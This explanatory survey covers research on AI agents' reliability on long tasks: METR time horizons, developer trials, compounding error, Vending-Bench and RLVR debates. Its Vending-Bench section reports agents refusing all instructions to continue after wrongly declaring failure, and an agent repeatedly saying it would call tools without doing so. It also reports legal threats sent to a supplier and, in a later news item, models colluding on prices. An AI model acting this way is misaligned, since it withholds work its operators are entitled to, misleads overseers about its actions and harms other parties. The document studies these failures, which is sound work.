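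Even the 80% horizon deserves some caution. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model improves only on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on any task.

### The first trend and how well it has held up

When the paper came out in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, about an hour. A later version of the paper includes o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Across the leading models in between, horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

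Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029. They also noted that o3 lay above the trend line and that progress might have sped up in 2024, in which case models could reach that horizon in 2027 or even late 2026. Later growth was closer to this faster trend. By January 2026, METR reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, whereas doubling every seven months would have increased them only 2.4-fold.

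The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note's author, who had a major role in writing the original paper, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A 10% increase in the measured horizon from one model to the next is within the noise.

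This uncertainty affects the doubling time much less because most of the errors are shared across models. If METR's experts all took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The points on a logarithmic graph would all move up by the same amount, and the slope of the line through them would stay the same.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR had treated each task's length as exactly known, although some lengths came from only a few attempts and others were guesses. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Taking failed human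 attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, it would have underestimated the length of the long tasks but not the short ones. Its estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too short, and the horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

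The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. A model's horizon can therefore almost double four times in that range with little increase in ability. They conclude that extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This most affects the steepness of the earlier part of the trend, since the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

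Forecasts are less well supported than either the horizons or the doubling time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to results from METR's enlarged set of tasks. The curves fit the existing results equally well but produced widely different forecasts. The analysis also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten, which is another reason to be careful with them.

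METR has meanwhile been running out of long tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since used new tasks to measure the much longer horizons of late 2026, though the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

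### Different horizons for different kinds of work

All of these figures are for software and research tasks that a program can score, the kind of work developers had been training their models to do. In July 2025 METR examined whether the horizon was similar for other kinds of work. It used published scores from nine benchmarks rather than running new tests, and estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the average slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

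The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming contests, similar to their horizons on METR's own tasks. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen, or using websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with an even chance of finishing a 100-minute programming task would therefore have an even chance of finishing a computer-use task of one to two and a half minutes.

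Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, which can give them the structure of a web page as text, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

Computer use was improving about as fast as the stronger subjects but was roughly two years behind. If two abilities keep doubling at the same rate, the weaker one will reach each level two years late and the ratio between them will never change. Models could therefore become far more useful at operating computers without their abilities becoming any more even, at least by this measure.

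Self-driving was improving more slowly. METR estimated from data on Tesla's cars that the horizon doubled about every 20 months, though it had to use a different method. Physical work can be even further behind. In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

These comparisons are rough. OSWorld had no detailed scores, so METR had to assume the slope of its curve. METR also estimated how long a good student should spend on each contest mathematics question. The benchmarks leave out most of the economy. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that hardly any of the benchmarks test.

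A time horizon makes no sense for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a very poor measure of its abilities because questions about long videos are often no more complicated than questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance software jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. This surprised METR, which could not explain it.

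### Passing the tests and passing review

Code can also pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published in August, measured this problem on 18 real requests from two large open-source projects. The requests had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

METR gave the requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, with the software already set up. It then ran the tests the human developer had written for the original solution, without having shown them to the agent. It discarded runs in which the agent had found that solution online.

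The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. This is close to the 44% that the time-horizon formula gives for a 1.3-hour task, using a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. Judged by the usual automatic scoring, these requests were no harder than METR's other tasks.

METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that the project could not accept any of them without substantial further work. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Of these four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not fully meet the request. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring these four up to standard, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken.

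Fifteen submissions is a small sample. If the true acceptance rate were 18%, there would still be a 5% chance that none would be accepted. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, not the maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR made little effort to elicit better performance, so a better scaffold or clearer instructions about each project's conventions might have prevented some of the faults.

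The Decoder reported in March 2026 on a later review in which maintainers judged agents' work. The share that passed automatic tests was, on average, 24 percentage points higher than the share maintainers accepted, and there was a gap for every model in the comparison. Maintainers rejected some of the work for poor style or for damaging other parts of the code, but "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic errors, where the agent had not fixed the original problem.

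These results support the idea that training on checkable answers shaped the models' uneven abilities, since a reward for passing tests does little to train a model to write good documentation. METR adds that this kind of training makes a realistic automatic benchmark very difficult to build. Developers can train on any task with an automatic score, so a benchmark that did not overstate the models' abilities would need more realistic tasks than those used in training.

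On the other hand, METR saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and tests. These skills may be improving as fast as core programming from a lower starting point, but a study of a single model can't show whether they are.

### The developer trial

METR also ran a trial to see whether AI helped people with their ordinary work. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools allowed, and the developers recorded how long it took. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not distort the result.

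Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

AI slowed the developers down on tasks of about an hour, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. METR thinks part of the explanation is that work can pass tests without being good enough to pass review. A developer who uses AI has to write instructions, wait, read the result and bring it up to the project's standard, and a time horizon doesn't include the time this takes. The developers also knew their projects well, so they may have been several times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses to measure how long tasks take people.

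The slowdown became one of the most quoted results about AI and programming, but it is a finding about the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
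| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR regards the new figures as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks the true saving is likely larger than it measured.

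The pay had also fallen, from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people who would have accepted some work without AI for more money. The time spent on each task became hard to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked or ran several agents at once.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration", unlike those of early 2025. This is probably right, but it relies heavily on interviews and on reasoning about who was missing from the study. Both new confidence intervals include the possibility of no change. METR has considered paying people more for short, intensive experiments, setting fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI.

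### Messier work and longer budgets

Most jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, whether resources are limited and whether the problem is new. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones.

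Even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic score, and none involved working with anyone else. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark, partly fills this gap with a simulated software company. An agent has to complete 175 office tasks by browsing the company's websites, writing code and exchanging messages with simulated colleagues. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best agents completed about 30% of the tasks on their own.

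That is a low score for tasks designed as ordinary office work, but the benchmark has no timed human baseline like the one behind METR's figures. The score therefore can't show whether agents failed because the tasks were long, because they were messy or because the websites were hard to use. Agents have also improved a great deal since those tests, so the 30% is not a guide to what they can do in late 2026.

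RE-Bench separates length from the other difficulties more cleanly, because people and agents can attempt the same problems with different amounts of time. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's AI Index in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts made much better use of the extra time and scored twice as high as the agents. A program scores the attempts, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain the reversal.

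## 2025: why models failed on long tasks

METR's time horizons show that models fail more often on longer tasks. The simplest explanation is compounding error, in which a small chance of a mistake at each step adds up to a large chance of failing the whole task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

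The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that earlier mistakes don't make later ones more likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If all of this were true, agents could do better on long tasks only by making fewer mistakes. But agents can also fail because they don't notice that something has gone wrong or have lost information they need.

### A half-life for AI agents

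Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding error to METR's results. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Success then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

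p = 2^(−t / h)

The symbols mean the same as in METR's formula, and the 50% horizon, h, is now also the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the measurements were.

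GPT-5 fits the half-life model less well. Its 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured about 25 minutes. The half-life model also predicts a 9% chance of success on an eight-hour task, compared with about 25% on METR's curve. GPT-5 therefore seems to fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

One way to explain this is that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data added one more adjustable number, k:

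p = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

If k is 1, the formula is the same as the half-life model. The failure rate falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6. With that value, the formula gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task, both much closer to METR's figures.

But the same pattern can appear even if the failure rate stays constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for GPT-5, with a half-life of 35 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 24 hours. Its average success rate would be 80% on 25-minute tasks and 50% on 137-minute tasks, as METR measured. This mixture is made up, but an explanation of this kind is plausible because METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of about two hours and always failed on others. Ord had raised this possibility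 in a footnote to the original paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that a METR curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task if its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Better measurements of the same kind would not show which pattern is correct. GPT-5's ratio also depends on the analysis. When Zhao fitted METR's original data with different weights, the slope for GPT-5 implied a ratio of about 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32. But in METR's larger set of 228 tasks, 19 of 20 models had ratios of a quarter or less.

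The mismatch is therefore fairly good evidence that no single failure rate applies to every task, but it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. The mismatch also makes high reliability very hard to predict. Ord notes that the falling-hazard curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that METR's data can't show which is right.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Combining results from people of different abilities would have a similar effect on the curve, so the slower decline is only weak evidence for his explanation.

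### Checking every step

METR's data show whether an agent finished a task, but not where it went wrong. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues built a task in which they could check each step. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not need to plan or use outside knowledge, so any error was a failure to carry out a known procedure.

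They also worked out what compounding error implies for progress. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point would hardly be visible on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can make progress seem to be slowing when models are becoming much more useful.

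Models that answered without reasoning did badly on the running total. All but the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which simple compounding of errors doesn't explain.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long history did some harm by itself. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect. When the researchers put wrong answers into the history, accuracy fell in all of these models, and adding more wrong answers lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models predict likely text, and another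 mistake is likely after a history full of them.

Reasoning fixed this particular problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the existing pattern. The software also removed their earlier chains of thought, so they worked on each turn afresh. Models without reasoning also improved when they could see only the last few turns, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything earlier. Telling models to recheck their previous answers helped much less, partly because they made new errors while checking.

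The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors occurred at a constant rate, Gemini's accuracy per step would be about 99.81% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would make GPT-5's list 18 times as long.

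This result makes it unlikely that simple slips are the main limit on GPT-5 in METR's tasks. A person taking ten seconds per step would need six hours for 2,176 steps, far longer than GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Errors can still accumulate in software work, where steps are much harder than adding two-digit numbers, but in that case the difficulty of the steps matters at least as much as their number.

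Models can also do worse on the early steps of a task when the whole task is longer. Zhao gave reasoning models a chain of calculations in which each result fed into the next, using numbers from two lists. The first half of the 48-step version was identical to the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B got all 24 of these steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Having more chances to make a mistake would not explain this drop, because the comparison covers the same 24 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same 48 steps when they were part of a 96-step task than when they were the whole task.

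Longer lists explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The model had a limit of 32,000 tokens, so it was far from running out of space. It may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or it may have made more errors because it wrote a longer chain of thought, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

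The result also limits what METR's data can show. Zhao used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. The main analyses found no sign of a falling failure rate, and they suggested a rising one for the five strongest models in the original data. But this conclusion holds only if the early steps of long tasks are as easy as those of short ones, which was false in the experiment. The experiment tested two small models on arithmetic, so it can't show whether this is also false for software work.

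### A simulated vending business

Real work is less rigid than keeping a running total, because an agent can often repair a mistake. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, tested this in *Vending-Bench* (2025) with a simulated vending machine business. The individual jobs are easy, but an agent has to keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches for wholesalers, orders goods from them by email and checks its balance. It instructs a second AI agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a program calculates sales from prices, product variety, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but stops early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final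 net worth, including unsold stock.

Each model had five runs. One person, who had not seen the task before, played for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

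Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied widely around its average. In its best run, it tracked how quickly each product sold and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The comparison with the person is also rough, because the person covered only 67 simulated days in five hours, while o3-mini reached day 222.

Most of the collapses began when agents misunderstood the delivery date in a supplier's email. They assumed the goods would be there that morning, when they could arrive later that day, so their attempts to stock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for another explanation and acted on it.

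In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure, with $476 still in its account. When the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime and refused all instructions to carry on. o3-mini, in its worst run, made the same mistake about a delivery. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote that it would use its tools but did not call them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that had already arrived.

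Models rarely recovered. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced hundreds of useless messages before it identified, from the date on an email, that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then had the machine stocked and began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents collapsed because their context windows were full. A context window is the text a model can take in at once, and the test limited it to the latest 30,000 tokens of each run. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window was full by day 51, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In tests of GPT-4o mini with different limits, agents with larger windows did worse.

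This is good evidence that growing input was not the main cause, because the input stops growing once the window is full. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because a full window loses its oldest messages, which could also cause a collapse some weeks later. The individual runs are better evidence against forgetting. Deliveries took a few days and windows often took about 50 days to fill, so the email that an agent misread was normally still in its window.

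Newer models can run these businesses for much longer. Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished a year with an average balance of $11,182, the highest of three competing models. This figure isn't comparable with scores from runs without competitors, partly because the competing models could email each other about prices.

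Agents still have a lot of room for improvement. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the version without competitors would earn about $63,000 in a year. A low balance could mean that an agent went off task for a month or that it haggled badly all year. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending businesses, says more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

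### Drifting from a workable path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task to see what goes wrong during a run. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as Gmail, Notion and online shop systems. Each of 22 models tried each task three times. Lee used only the 22.5% of model-task pairs with both successes and failures, so differences in model ability or task difficulty could not explain the results.

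For each task, Lee defined a workable path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's closeness to the path is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the total number of different tools in the run and the set combined. If the path has four tools, and an agent uses three of them plus one other, its score is 3/5, or 0.6.

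Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. Lee found no clear difference during the first half of a run, a small one after three-quarters and a larger one by the end. After an agent called a tool outside the path, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the path too. Lee concludes that agents drift from the path gradually and that each departure makes another more likely, much as errors did in the running-total task.

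The evidence that drift causes failure is weaker than Lee suggests. An agent may try unusual tools because something has already gone wrong, in which case the drift is a symptom. A single detour can also take several calls in a row, so one departure following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. And the difference between successful and failed runs was smaller on longer tasks, which Lee explains by saying that longer tasks give agents more chances to recover. If so, drift can't be the main reason longer tasks are harder.

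Lee estimates that if the third of runs furthest from the path were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody had tried this when the paper came out. The estimate assumes that the restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do, so a real trial could easily show a smaller gain.

### Steps, context and memory

The length of a task is different from the amount an agent can remember, though descriptions of these failures often confuse the two. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether the whole system keeps information for later. An agent with a short context window can work through thousands of steps if its scaffold summarises its progress. A model with a large window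 may remember nothing from yesterday's conversation. An assistant that stores a user's preferences for years may only do short tasks, such as booking a table.

Models don't always use the information in their context window, so a bigger window won't fix some failures on long tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) discusses a study of web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came within a longer history. The agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, even though the necessary information was still there. In another study, software agents reread files they had already processed and repeated calls that had failed.

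Accumulated slips best explain failures on tasks that allow no repairs and need every step to be right, such as the long sums. They probably also contribute to failures in software work, but nobody has measured how much. Giving a model a verified intermediate result can help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

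Failure to notice and recover from mistakes explains the vending machine collapses much better. The agents' first mistake was harmless, and they had the time and money to correct it. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in annotated failures from three other agent benchmarks. They estimate that agents repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which sets household tasks described in text. These are rough judgements by people who were looking for the pattern, but they suggest that the pattern is common.

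The evidence that missing memory caused these failures is weaker. Vending-Bench agents sometimes forgot orders, but they had a notepad and searchable storage with no set limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never looked one up. It used its memory poorly, and more storage would not fix that. None of these experiments restored lost information to a failing agent to see whether it recovered, which would be the most direct test. The experiments also included little work that depends on months of experience with one company or project, where missing memory could matter much more.

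Some failures on long tasks may have little to do with length. In Lee's data, 65% of the model-task pairs failed on all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to prove that a model can't do a task, but in many of these pairs the model probably lacked an ability the task required.

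## Autumn 2025: competing explanations of the unevenness

The reasons models fail on long tasks don't explain why a model that does well in programming contests reads clocks badly. Between October and December 2025, researchers and commentators put forward five broader explanations. Models may be strong mainly where developers could train them on checkable answers, or they may be poor at applying what they learn to anything new. They may lack something that most jobs need, such as lasting memory. One weak step may hold back a whole job, and some gaps may come from features of the world that better models will take a long time to overcome.

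### Training where answers can be checked

Karpathy argued in November 2025 that the best guide to what AI will do well is whether a program can verify the result. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy wrote that a model can practise a task if developers can restart the task, run many attempts and reward each one automatically. On other tasks, models have to improve through generalisation, where training on one task helps with another, or through weaker methods such as imitation. According to the copy of the post on MarketNews, Karpathy thought this difference drove the jagged frontier.

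In his December review of the year, reproduced in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Weichart, 2026), Karpathy compared language models to ghosts rather than animals. He was not surprised that their strengths differed so much from those of humans, because evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, while training shapes language models to imitate text, collect rewards for solving maths puzzles and win votes on LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

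This explanation predicts rapid progress in mathematics, code and puzzles, and slower progress in creative work, strategy and tasks that require common sense about a particular situation. The results up to April 2025 mostly fit. Freelance software jobs and clock reading fit less well, because models were still bad at them even though a program can grade both. In 2026 Karpathy added that a model's strengths also depend on how much attention developers give a task in training, as another post on MarketNews describes.

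The revised explanation covers more cases but is harder to disprove. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so anyone can explain a weakness at a checkable task by saying that developers gave it too little attention. A fair test would need a record of the training tasks, made before the results were known.

Researchers are also trying to train models without automatic checks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as limited to verifiable tasks and proposes that models learn to reason from demonstrations instead. If such methods work well, how easily a task can be checked will become a poorer guide to how well models do it.

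### The student who practises for 10,000 hours

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). Sutskever found it confusing that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to apologise and introduce a second bug, then fix that one by bringing back the first.

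Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. He also thought that developers design training tasks that resemble the tests because they want good scores when they release a model. If models also generalise badly, as he believes they do, this would explain the gap between their test scores and their performance in real work.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

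Sutskever went further and said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, which would help a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and their ancestors had no use for either. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. One reason to doubt this, Coey suggests, is that the ability to reason scientifically may have helped those ancestors too.

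If Sutskever is right, training a model on one more kind of task will fix its weakness at that task but leave most of its other weaknesses in place. Patel pointed out that developers could respond by continuing to add training tasks, or by looking for a way of learning that carries over between tasks.

The interview states the idea clearly but is weak evidence for it. Sutskever relied on anecdotes and analogies. He also runs a company that is betting on a different approach, and he declined to describe the learning principle he had in mind. Several research groups have tested related claims by training models.

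### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Training emphasis would explain less of the profile if RLVR could only bring out what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after RLVR. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to the slides Yue and colleagues presented there.

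The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but it has a 99% chance of solving any given problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training then raises its chance to 90% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises to 72%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 80%.

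Yue and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821 from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
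| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but the number it could solve at all fell slightly. Similarly, on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained by another group solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, widened the range of problems the model could solve.

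The evidence that training added no new abilities is stronger than the evidence that it removed old ones. The researchers compared six training algorithms after roughly equal training, and models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model's 69.1% pass@256 on the new problems. The 450-step run also generated only about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. When the researchers raised the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model did better at large k but still fell behind the base model. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

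### Lucky answers and longer training

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers, since a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, which they checked with another AI model. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

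They also showed why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of answers with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and an answer with correct reasoning beats this average by

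α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

If p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, answers with correct reasoning earn 0.64 more than the average, and those with faulty reasoning earn 0.16 less. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though it rewards some lucky answers. But the argument holds only if the model reasons correctly at least occasionally.

Luck is probably only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found that it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

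Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported a much stronger counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in the family used for training, even with 128 attempts at each.

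Ordinary RLVR failed because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers therefore gave partial credit at first, rewarding a program for each test it passed. This produced a few complete solutions, and the researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all 100.

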